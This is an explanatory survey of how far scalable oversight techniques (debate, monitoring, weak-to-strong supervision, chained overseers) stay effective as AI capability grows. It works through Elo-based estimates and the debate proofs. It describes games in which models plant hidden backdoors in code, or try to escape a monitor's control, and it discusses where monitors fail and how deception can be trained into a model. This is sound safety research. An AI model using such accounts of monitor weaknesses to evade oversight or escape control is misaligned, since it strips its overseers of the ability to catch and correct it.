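# Estimating the capability range over which an oversight technique stays effective

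## What it means for oversight to work only within a range

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways for a person or an AI model to supervise a more capable AI system. Developers shape their models largely by judging outputs and rewarding the better ones, and they rely on similar judgements to catch mistakes and misconduct once a model is in use. Both tasks get harder when the judge cannot tell, for example, a sound proof from a subtly flawed one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues with raising the question of how to reliably supervise a system whose abilities may exceed the evaluator's.

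The effort that review takes is a large part of the difficulty. If an AI agent fixes a bug in a big code base and submits the change for review, a good engineer could eventually work out whether the fix is sound and whether it opens a security hole, but the agent may submit hundreds of changes a day. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* treats this as the more central case. People could understand any one action given enough time, but what they catch in practice depends on how much effort they can spend on each. On this view, oversight mostly fails gradually, as actions get subtler while the effort available to review them stays the same.

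The overseer is the person or AI model that judges, supervises or monitors another model, called the overseen model, which is usually the more capable of the two. Researchers have proposed several techniques to help overseers supervise more capable models. A technique that works on one generation of models may fail on the next, so developers need to know the range of capability over which they can rely on it.

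### The main techniques

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, who decides which is right. Each side is meant to expose flaws the judge would not have found alone, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes as drawing out adversarial information. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. Consultancy began as a baseline, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that it has the same structure as ordinary use, where someone must decide whether to accept one model's answer.

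Weak-to-strong supervision is a training method in which a weaker model labels a set of examples and developers train a stronger model on those labels, some of which are wrong. The weaker model stands in for a human supervising a task beyond their ability. The method succeeds to the extent that the stronger model outperforms the weaker one instead of copying its errors.

Monitoring happens while a model is working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is now often a language model that reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts), or both, and can block an action before it does harm, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill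 and colleagues explain in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose many signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, acknowledges that some misbehaviour gets past any such monitor and warns that models' reasoning may not stay readable.

Developers can also add control protocols, measures that aim to limit harm even from a model working against its overseers.

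### Floor, ceiling and required reliability

A technique's capability range is the span of capability levels of the overseen model at which the technique meets a required reliability, for a given task and overseer. The lower end of the range is its floor and the upper end is its ceiling. The required reliability is the success rate below which the technique counts as having failed. The capability gap is the difference in capability between the overseer and the overseen model on a stated scale.

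The claim "Debate works up to level X" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out the task, the judge and how often debate has to succeed.

How much an overseer's capability matters depends on the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one model to flag another's wrong answers and tested whether stronger verifiers did this better. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the correlation between the verifier's capability lead and its accuracy at flagging errors was 0.63. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the correlation was a statistically negligible 0.12, and verifiers of the same size but from a different model family did best. School mathematics problems showed no clear trend. These results compare peers with stronger verifiers, so they don't settle how much less effective a weaker overseer would be on each task, but a single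 answer for all tasks looks unlikely.

A description of the overseer should include its computing power as well as the model used, because the same monitor can have a different ceiling when it has more computing power. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weak monitor watching a strong agent does better when it gets more computing power to think with, and that it improves faster with the extra computing power when it can read the agent's chain of thought.

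How reliable oversight needs to be depends on what happens when it fails. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from US safety standards, which call for fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 hours and less than one core-damage event per 10,000 years of running a nuclear reactor. A company sorting customer complaints could accept much lower reliability, but even 90% would be too low for a company letting AI agents run its own security.

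In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to use debate to check answers to chemistry questions. It uses a judge rated 1000 on a general capability scale and runs debates between models rated from 1100 to 1500. It then repeats the debates with a slightly better judge.

| Rating of the debating models | Correct verdicts, judge rated 1000 | Correct verdicts, judge rated 1100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 86% | 87% |
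| 1200 | 94% | 95% |
| 1300 | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| 1400 | 93% | 99.2% |
| 1500 | 78% | 93% |

With the weaker judge, debate passes at 1200, 1300 and 1400 if the developer requires 90%. Linear interpolation between the measured points puts the floor near 1150 and the ceiling near 1420, a range of about 270 points. If the developer requires 99%, only the 1300 row passes, and interpolation gives a range about seven points wide. If the developer had tested only at 1200 and 1400, it would have concluded that debate never reaches 99%.

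Small experiments cannot find the narrow ranges over which a technique is highly reliable, because they cannot measure success rates precisely enough to establish a figure like the 99.2% in the 1300 row. A technique with a true success rate of 98% will still get at least 99 out of 100 right about two times in five. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had the same problem with its capability measurements. It estimates that measuring performance at 99% reliability would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of difficulty, with well under 1% of them broken or wrongly marked.

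### Why there is a floor

Debate does worse in the top row of the table, where the debaters are weakest, even though weak models ought to be easier to oversee. This is because debate relies on the overseen models for part of the work. A critic that cannot find the error in its opponent's argument has nothing useful to tell the judge, and a critic that raises a false alarm leaves the judge worse off. The better judge hardly helps in that row because the debaters' ability limits the result.

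A technique's failure below its capability floor often matters little, because the overseer may be able to check such simple models directly. It becomes a problem when the overseer is too weak to do that.

The overseer needs some minimum ability, and if it falls short the range is empty. That minimum depends on what the technique requires the overseer to do. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The revisions improved the strong model's performance without changing its weights. The weak model only had to avoid misleading the strong one and did not need to know the right answer. Labelling the answers would have required more ability. This is some reason to expect that overseers too weak to label answers can still critique them, although they may have trouble checking that their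 critiques aren't misleading.

Engels and colleagues build such thresholds into their model of oversight. A player below a certain level of general capability has no skill at a given oversight task; their example is a toddler playing chess. Above that level, skill rises with general capability until it reaches a second level, where it stops rising because there is nothing more to gain. Their example here is two perfect players at noughts and crosses.

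### A ceiling on capability or a ceiling on the gap

In the table, accuracy with the better judge drops at a debater capability 100 points higher, which is also how much the judge improved. The limit is therefore on the gap between judge and debaters. At 90% reliability, a judge can handle debaters about 420 points ahead of it, whatever its own capability, so a better judge can handle stronger debaters. If the limit were on absolute capability, accuracy would have dropped at 1400 with both judges, and improving the judge would have made no difference.

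Chain-of-thought monitoring may have an absolute ceiling. It works only while models put the reasoning that matters into readable text, and a more capable monitor cannot recover reasoning that is missing from the text. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded from 25 expert interviews and a literature review that the properties current oversight depends on are likely to erode unless developers intervene. By December 2026, AISI's tests of new models showed many of those properties weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Greater capability may not explain all of this weakening, because developers' choices about a model's architecture and training also affect how readable its reasoning is. Two equally capable models could therefore fall on opposite sides of the ceiling.

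The distinction matters most when the overseer is a person. Unaided human judges don't improve every few months as models do, so for them a ceiling on the gap is as fixed as a ceiling on capability. Much of the case for using AI models as overseers is that they can improve along with the models they oversee. If Engels and colleagues are right about the second plateau, even that has a limit, because an overseer that has reached its best performance on a task gets no better at it as its general capability increases.

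### Putting capability on a scale

Every figure so far depends on being able to measure how capable a model is and how far one model leads another. There are several ways to measure this, but none is satisfactory.

Engels and colleagues took their general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo scores, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' scores predicts how often each wins; a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. These scores measure how often a model wins votes, and people may vote for a pleasant answer over a correct one. Engels and colleagues suspected this when some weaker models in their experiments did not perform as their ratings predicted. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the wider point that Elo works well for chess because being good at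 chess is nearly the same as winning at it, whereas being good at coding is not the same as beating another model at coding tests.

Benchmark scores, the percentage of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right, are easier to obtain but harder to interpret as distances. They usually rank models correctly, but they don't show whether the step from 60% to 70% is as big as the step from 85% to 95%, and once two models both score near 100%, they no longer show the gap between them. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one index, which helps with the last problem. Lewis objects that the spacing on this index comes from an assumption about the shape of the curve that links capability to scores. Changing the units, as Epoch did when it moved GPT-5 from 2.7 to 150, is harmless, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but a different curve would change which gaps count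 as equal.

METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, the time a skilled human takes to complete a task. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mainly in software, then fits a curve to each AI model's results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives the 80% version. The estimates are rough. In January 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval running from under two hours to more than twenty. Comparisons between two models are somewhat tighter, because models tend to fail the same tasks.

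Equal multiples of time can also be unequal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Measuring capability in plain minutes is worse. Lewis observes that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would exceed all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

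A rule such as "the judge can cope with models up to 420 points ahead" carries over from one generation to the next only if a 420-point gap represents the same difference in capability at both levels. A ceiling on the gap therefore depends on reliable distances, which capability scales measure worst, while a ceiling on absolute capability requires only that the scale rank models in the correct order.

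Any single capability scale also hides how unevenly a model performs across tasks. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the judge a capability κ<sub>J</sub> and the two models κ<sub>1</sub> and κ<sub>2</sub>, assumes that accuracy rises with κ according to one function for all three, and defines the usual oversight problem as κ<sub>J</sub> < min(κ<sub>1</sub>, κ<sub>2</sub>). This is a reasonable starting point for a proof, but METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found time horizons for operating a computer by sight 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks.

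Uneven capabilities should worry overseers most when the weakness is in judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments and that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Much of an overseer's work is weighing arguments and devising tests. A model with a good coding score may be a poor judge of open-ended work, and its general capability score will then understate the gap between it and the model it oversees. Engels and colleagues partly address this by giving each model two Elo scores for each oversight task,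 one as overseer and one as the model trying to get past the overseer, and then measuring how each score rises with general capability.

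## Predicting oversight success from the gap between two models

Engels and colleagues proposed a way for a developer to predict how often oversight will succeed, given the capability of its overseer and a rough estimate of its next model's capability. They treat oversight as a game that the overseer either wins or loses, and have many pairs of models play it. They fit two curves to the results, one for each role, that relate a model's skill at the game to its general capability. The difference between the overseer's skill on its curve and the overseen model's skill on the other gives a predicted success rate for any pair, including those that have never played.

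### From win rates to scores

The raw data for each game are a table of win rates. Every model plays as overseer against every model in the overseen role, and each cell holds the share of games that the overseer won. The study used 15 models, so a full table has 225 cells. Their Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o. All are well behind the models of late 2026.

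From this table come each model's two Elo scores for the game, E<sub>G</sub> as overseer and E<sub>H</sub> in the overseen role. (The letters come from the paper's names for the two roles, Guard and Houdini.) A model can score very differently in the two roles, since being good at spotting faults in code does not require being good at hiding them. The predicted probability that the overseer wins is the standard Elo formula:

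p = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning, while a 400-point lead gives 91% and a 400-point deficit gives 9%. A computer search finds the scores that make the observed results most likely, and repeating the search on 200 resampled datasets gives the margins of error. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 100 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

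Replacing 225 win rates with 30 scores is reasonable only if skill at the game is a single quantity in each role. Suppose overseer A beats model X in 75% of games and model Y in 50%, and overseer B beats X in 50%. By the formula, A leads X by 191 points, Y is level with A, and B is level with X, so B should trail Y by 191 points and win 25% of their games. If B instead wins 45%, perhaps because it doesn't share Y's blind spots, no set of scores will fit all four results. Such pair effects probably exist, since in the work on cross-model disagreement described earlier, the best verifiers on one exam came from a different model family.

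Elo scores are also hard to estimate at the high reliabilities that oversight often needs. A player that wins every game has no finite score. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which rated AI players of the video game StarCraft II, calls such a rating saturated and recommends adding new opponents. Adding a stronger opponent also helps with oversight. If an overseer beats a strong model 90% of the time, and that model's score is 382 points above a weaker one's, the formula predicts that the overseer beats the weaker one 98.8% of the time. Measuring that rate directly would take many games. But the prediction depends on the formula being accurate at extreme win rates, where there are few losses to check it against.

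### From general capability to skill at the game

These scores describe models that have already played. To predict results for a model that has not, Engels and colleagues relate the game score to the model's general (Chatbot Arena) rating g, using a line with the two plateaus described earlier:

- E(g) = E<sub>1</sub> when g is at or below g<sub>1</sub>
- E(g) = E<sub>1</sub> + α(g − g<sub>1</sub>) when g is between g<sub>1</sub> and g<sub>2</sub>
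- E(g) = E<sub>2</sub> when g is at or above g<sub>2</sub>

Between g<sub>1</sub> and g<sub>2</sub>, the slope α is the number of game points a model gains per point of general rating. The paper calls this shape a double ReLU, after a function used in neural networks.

A set of models may cover only part of the curve, so the paper compares four shapes: a straight line, a line with a lower plateau, a line with an upper plateau, and a line with both. It chooses between them with the Akaike information criterion, 2(k − ln L), where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. A lower value is better, so adding a plateau improves the score only if it raises ln L by more than 1. This reduces the risk of mistaking noise for a plateau, but a straight-line fit is then no evidence that the line stays straight beyond the data.

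A simple counting game did show all three parts. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play for them. Weak models' programs often broke the rules, middling models' programs improved steadily as the models' general rating rose, and the strongest models' programs played perfectly. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then ending successive turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21, so scores on the upper plateau stayed higher for going first than for going second.

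Once both sides of an oversight game have reached their upper plateaus, making either side more capable no longer changes the overseer's chance of winning. If the overseer's plateau is far enough above the other side's to give the required reliability, the technique stays effective however capable the models become. If it isn't, improving the overseer won't help, and only changing the game could.

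However, the curve cannot produce a floor. The line for the overseen model never falls, so a more capable model is never easier to oversee. That seems right for a monitor searching for hidden faults but wrong for debate, where weak debaters give the judge little useful information. In an early version of the paper, Engels and colleagues set any slightly negative slope to zero because they considered it noise around a flat line. For debaters, one would also expect a negative slope near a floor, where judges do better as the debaters improve.

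### How the ceiling follows from the two lines

On the rising parts of the curves, an overseer with general rating x has a game score of a<sub>G</sub> + m<sub>G</sub>x, and an overseen model with general rating g has a score of a<sub>H</sub> + m<sub>H</sub>g. The a's are the intercepts, which set how high each line starts, and the m's are the slopes. Let L be the lead that the overseer needs. Oversight meets the required reliability as long as the overseer's score exceeds the other by at least L, which puts the ceiling at

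g* = (a<sub>G</sub> − a<sub>H</sub> + m<sub>G</sub>x − L) / m<sub>H</sub>

Raising the overseer's general rating by one point therefore raises the ceiling by m<sub>G</sub>/m<sub>H</sub> points. If the slopes are equal, the ceiling stays a fixed gap above the overseer. If the overseer's slope is steeper, the gap it can manage widens as it improves. If the overseer's slope is close to zero, the ceiling hardly moves as the overseer improves, so in practice it is a limit on absolute capability.

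Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference gives the required lead, L = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(p/(1 − p)). Suppose an overseer has a game score of 1,400 and the line for overseen models is E<sub>H</sub> = 800 + (g − 1,000), which has a slope of 1.

| Required reliability | Lead needed, in game points | Ceiling, in general rating |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 382 | 1,218 |
| 99% | 798 | 802 |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | 400 |

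If oversight must succeed 90% of the time, the overseer can manage models with a game score of up to 1,018, which corresponds to a general rating of 1,218 on this line. At 99%, the limits fall to a game score of 602 and a general rating of 802. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, lowers the general rating limit by about 400 points, which is more than the 274-point range of all the models in the study, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o.

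How much the ceiling falls when a developer requires higher reliability depends on the slope for overseen models. Raising the required success rate from 90% to 99% lowers the ceiling by 417 points if the slope is 1, and by 833 points if it is 0.5. A shallow slope helps oversight because success declines slowly as models improve, but for the same reason, a developer that needs higher reliability must lower the ceiling much further to get it.

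Overseeing a weaker model may not help enough. If the line for overseen models is flat at a game score of 650 for general ratings of 850 and below, the overseer's lead never exceeds 750 points and its success rate never exceeds 98.7%. This overseer then can't reach 99% against any model, however weak, so the capability range at that standard is empty.

### What the four games showed

In the study's version of the party game Mafia, five players in the overseer's role tried to identify one hidden opponent through discussion and voting. Scores in both roles rose roughly linearly with general rating, but the overseers' scores rose faster. The ceiling should therefore rise faster than the overseer improves. Engels and colleagues caution that different rules, such as several hidden opponents or players of mixed ability, could change the slopes.

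In Debate, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were the overseen side. The judge read three rounds of argument without seeing the source text, then chose a side. Better judges chose correctly more often, while debaters gained almost nothing from a higher general rating. Because m<sub>H</sub> is close to zero, the ceiling formula divides by a very small number. If the judge has the required lead, the ceiling is very high. If it doesn't, using weaker debaters would not help. These slopes are the most encouraging pair in the paper, but they come from 20 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Strong debaters may have more room to mislead on specialised subjects.

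Backdoor Code gave the opposite result. The overseen model tried to plant a hidden fault in a working program, and the overseer had to decide whether the program was clean. Overseers had higher scores throughout because planting a fault was hard, partly because the altered program still had to pass unseen tests. But the overseers' line was nearly flat, while the line for overseen models was steep. These slopes suggest that overseen models are nearing the capability at which oversight fails and that a better overseer would barely raise that limit, even though the win rates alone look reassuring. Engels and colleagues point out that a future model could be better at planting faults than at finding them.

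Wargames simulated the containment of an AI system. One model played a system trying to leave its developer's control, another played the monitor, and Gemini 2.0 Flash narrated events and decided who won. Performance in both roles rose with general capability, more steeply for the overseers, although results in the overseen role were much more scattered. The win rates partly reflect the narrator's judgments of plausibility. Engels and colleagues revised the rules several times to make the overseen side's task harder, but the results barely changed. They left out Claude 3.5 Haiku, which often refused to take part.

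| Game | Overseer's slope | Overseen model's slope | What the slopes imply for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Steeper of the two | Positive | Rises faster than the overseer improves |
| Debate | Positive | Close to zero | Very distant if the judge is good enough; otherwise the range is empty |
| Backdoor Code | Close to zero | Steep | Almost fixed, whatever the overseer |
| Wargames | Steeper of the two | Positive | Rises faster than the overseer improves |

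The paper recommends designing oversight so that the overseer has a higher intercept and a steeper slope, and the overseen model has a shallow slope. The intercepts deserve as much attention as the slopes because even with favourable slopes, as in Mafia and Wargames, the ceiling will rise as overseers improve but may still start far too low to be useful.

### Chains of overseers

If one overseer cannot manage a 400-point gap, a developer might cross it in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and ask how many stages give the best chance of success.

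Let D be the gap in general rating between the first overseer and the final model, which is the target, and let d be the gap between their game scores. A chain of n equal steps puts a new model every D/n points. Set the first overseer's game score to zero and number the steps from j = 0. The overseer at step j is jD/n general points above the first one, so its game score is

G<sub>j</sub> = m<sub>G</sub> × jD/n

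The target's game score is d. The model overseen at step j falls short of the target by D − (j + 1)D/n general points, so its game score is

H<sub>j</sub> = d − m<sub>H</sub> × (D − (j + 1)D/n)

The chain succeeds only if every step succeeds. If the steps are independent, the probability that they all succeed is the product of their separate probabilities:

P(n) = ∏ 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(H<sub>j</sub> − G<sub>j</sub>)/400</sup>), taken over j = 0 to n − 1

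When both slopes are 1, the terms containing j cancel. Every step then has the same difference in scores, d − D + D/n, and the product becomes a power:

P(n) = (1 + 10<sup>(d − D + D/n)/400</sup>)<sup>−n</sup>

If the general gap is 400 and the game-specific gap is 0, the target plays its role in the game exactly as well as the first overseer plays the other role.

| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
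|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 360 | 89% | 31% |

Two steps are best. Splitting the gap makes each step easier, but with diminishing returns. However small the steps are, the overseer's lead never goes above 400 points, its advantage in this game over an overseen model of equal general capability. Each step therefore fails at least 9% of the time, and a long chain has many chances to fail.

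Chaining helps only where overseers have such an advantage. If d equals D, equally capable models are evenly matched, and any overseen model stronger than its overseer is more likely to win than lose. With both gaps at 400, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6%. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this case and in the limit where the game becomes very hard for overseers.

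When overseers have a huge advantage, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, where D is the gap in general rating. This is one step for roughly every 174 points. For a gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives 8.6 and the numerical search gives nine. In some of the paper's cases where the game favours the overseer, chaining raises the odds of success from about one in twenty to about twenty to one.

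In the paper's results, oversight gets easier when the general gap D increases and the game-specific gap d stays the same. With d = 0 and D = 800, the best chain has five steps and succeeds 88% of the time, compared with 58% when D = 400. These are two different games, and in the one with D = 800 the overseen model must gain twice as much general capability to draw level with the first overseer. Within a single game where capability helps the overseen model, making that model stronger raises both gaps, so the result does not mean that stronger models are easier to oversee.

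### The estimates at a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues applied the chain calculation to their fitted lines. At a general gap of 400 points, and with the best number of steps for each game, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. All four rates are well below the 90% reliability at which the hypothetical chemistry judge described earlier could handle a gap of that size.

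*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* correctly cites these estimates as showing that debate has the highest success rate at a fixed gap, but most of debate's large lead comes from there being only two answers to choose from. A judge guessing at random wins half of all debates, so the 51.7% is less than two points better than chance, while a random player almost never wins the other games. Chaining debates adds a further difficulty, because each of two steps would have to succeed 71% of the time for the pair to beat a single guess.

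The headline figure can also mislead when it is cited. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), which studies deception in negotiations between stronger and weaker language models, draws on the framework and repeats the summary in the paper's abstract, that chained oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time at a 400-point gap. Oversight fails in at least 86% of cases in the three games where guessing doesn't help, but a reader could easily take the summary to mean that it works about half the time.

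Success falls further as the gap grows. In a shorter account of their work, Engels and colleagues report that it drops close to zero beyond about 1,000 points, though for debate it should not fall below 50%, the success rate expected from guessing. The best number of steps keeps rising with the gap in every game except Backdoor Code, where it rises to two and then returns to one. This happens because at higher capability levels the steeper line for overseen models overtakes the overseers' line, removing the advantage that makes chaining worthwhile.

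All of these figures are extrapolations. The largest gap between any two models in the study was 274 points, so a chain that crosses 400 points must include at least one model stronger or weaker than any that played. The calculation assumes that such a model would lie exactly on the fitted line.

### Whether the steps are independent

Engels and colleagues measured single steps and multiplied their success rates, without running a full chain. They acknowledge that dependence between real steps could make errors either compound or shrink. In the two-step example above, each step fails 24% of the time. The chain would succeed 58% of the time if the failures were independent, 76% if they always happened together, and 52% if they never did. The uncertainty is much greater for long chains. Ten steps that each succeed 89% of the time would all succeed 31% of the time if they were independent, but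 the true figure could be anything from zero to 89%.

One reason to expect overseers' failures to coincide is that overseers often depend on the same kind of evidence. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) considers a stack of judges in which the first checks a model's written answer, the second checks the first judge, and so on. If each judge sees only what the layer below passes on, no later judge, however capable, can draw a distinction that the first judge lacked the information to draw. In the Elo model's chains, by contrast, each overseer examines a new model directly and gets new evidence. But if every overseer reads only text, they will all miss a fault that leaves no trace in it.

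The larger difficulty is that winning a game does not produce a trustworthy overseer for the next step. An overseer that wins at Backdoor Code has caught a planted fault, but the model that planted it is no more trustworthy as a result. Getting a trustworthy overseer would take something more, such as further training or replacing the model, which the games do not include. The product formula is best read as the chance that no overseer in the chain loses its game, assuming that each model then oversees the next one honestly.

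### Whether the lines keep rising

The estimates also assume that neither line flattens. In the two-step example, the second overseer needs a game score of 200. If overseers reach their upper plateau at 100, the second step succeeds only 64% of the time and the chain 49% of the time, slightly worse than not chaining. Using unequal steps, with the intermediate model 100 points above the first overseer, where the plateau begins, brings success back up to 54%. Engels and colleagues considered only equal steps and described their results as a lower bound on what chaining could achieve with the fitted lines.

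A plateau on the other side would help the overseer. If there is a limit to how well anyone can hide a fault in a short program, models beyond that limit are no harder to oversee. For models far beyond those in the study, which side flattens first probably matters more than either slope, and data covering 274 points can do little to show which side that will be.

### Whether prompted deception is a fair test

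The overseen models deceived because their instructions told them to. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to behave adversarially, but they could not fine-tune many of them because they were proprietary. They accept that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. If so, the lines for overseen models are too low and the ceilings are too high. In the worked example, if training added 100 game points to an overseen model, the 90% ceiling would fall from 1,218 to 1,118.

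Developers could produce such a model without intending to. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that the later stages of training can accidentally teach a model to deceive, because developers optimise only a proxy for what they want. They study a defence that uses a lie detector to pick out suspicious responses while people or models label the training data. Deception learned in this way has been through many rounds of selection against an overseer, and a single prompt cannot imitate that process.

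The games err in the other direction by having the overseen model always try to win. Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic versions will yield an estimate of the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who according to an apocryphal story put the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere at less than three in 100,000. They also use it to calculate a half-life for human control when the risk recurs. But these games can only estimate the probability that oversight fails if the model tries to escape. The overall risk also depends on how likely the model is to try, which win rates don't measure.

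### Whether general capability is the right predictor

If Chatbot Arena voters tend to favour pleasant answers, the horizontal axis of every curve measures capability less accurately. A better capability scale could fix this. It would be more serious if general capability, however well measured, had little to do with whether an overseer succeeds.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine language models acted as monitors and decided whether to block an action. The researchers could calculate the best possible accuracy from the information available. When that information was enough to settle every case, the monitors still did little better than chance, falling short of the best possible accuracy by 39 percentage points on average. The shortfall ranged from 30 to 49 points and showed no clear relation to capability (rank correlation 0.15, p = 0.71). A program of about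 20 lines achieved the best possible accuracy. The researchers then added one sentence to the monitors' instructions to ask whether the value shown was the right kind for the field that requested it, and accuracy rose to 99.7% and 100%.

Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect of capability, as the paper acknowledges. A flat line for overseers also doesn't refute the Elo model, which allows any slope, and the Elo study found a nearly flat one in Backdoor Code. The effect of the extra sentence is harder to reconcile with the model. On the Elo formula, a success rate of 99.7% corresponds to a lead of about 1,009 points, while a rate near chance corresponds to a lead near zero. One sentence made more difference than the entire 274-point spread of models in the Elo study would make even at a slope of 3. A fitted curve describes a set of models with a particular set of instructions,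 so a developer that finds a low ceiling should try better instructions before concluding that it needs a better overseer. Better prompting could also raise the scores of the overseen models.

The 2026 papers that discuss the Elo model mostly use it as background and do not re-estimate its curves on newer models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* cites it but instead adapts conformal methods, which use data from known cases to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate. This guarantee requires no capability scale or assumption about slopes. It generally does require new cases to resemble those used to set the threshold, so a developer cannot calibrate the threshold on a model that does not yet exist.

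## When debate helps a weaker judge

In Engels and colleagues' debate game, more capable debaters hardly reduced the judge's success, which would mean that debate stays effective even when the debaters are far more capable than the judge. The theory of debate gives some reason to expect this. Experiments from 2026 show that debate's effectiveness depends heavily on the judge and on whether the debaters have trained against that judge.

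### The theoretical case against an early ceiling

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases its proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater does best by telling the truth, because a capable opponent will expose anything false. In that case, making both debaters more capable does no harm, and the judge does not need to be as capable as they are.

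An example about counting prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a question it could not answer alone. One debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below about a million, and how many of them fall in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and the other debater, Bob, points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob picks again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime. The judge does some addition and subtraction and tests that one number. Doubling the range adds only one round. If Alice's total was right, Bob never has a false count to point to.

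Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a program can judge answers directly only for questions in NP, whose answers come with evidence that can be checked quickly. If it instead judges a debate between perfect players, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger. PSPACE covers whatever a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took, including perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on turns. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake on the final check. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough judges.

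Real debaters have limited computing power, so an honest one might lose simply because the truth took too long to work out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) designs debates that an honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults human judgement on only a few points, ideally a fixed number however large the problem. The proof treats human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers every question correctly.

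A judge also needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) represent a computation as a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of that gate, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit of s gates this takes log<sub>2</sub>(s) + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion gates. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, and the judge must check that gate without error.

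All three proofs therefore place no limit on the debaters' capability, provided the judge can settle one small step correctly. A judge that gets the last step wrong at random 5% of the time will give the wrong verdict in about 5% of debates. If the developer requires 99% reliability, the capability range is empty. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards the kind of step the judge gets wrong. More capable debaters should be better at finding such steps, which would again limit how capable the debaters can be before debate stops working.

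### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

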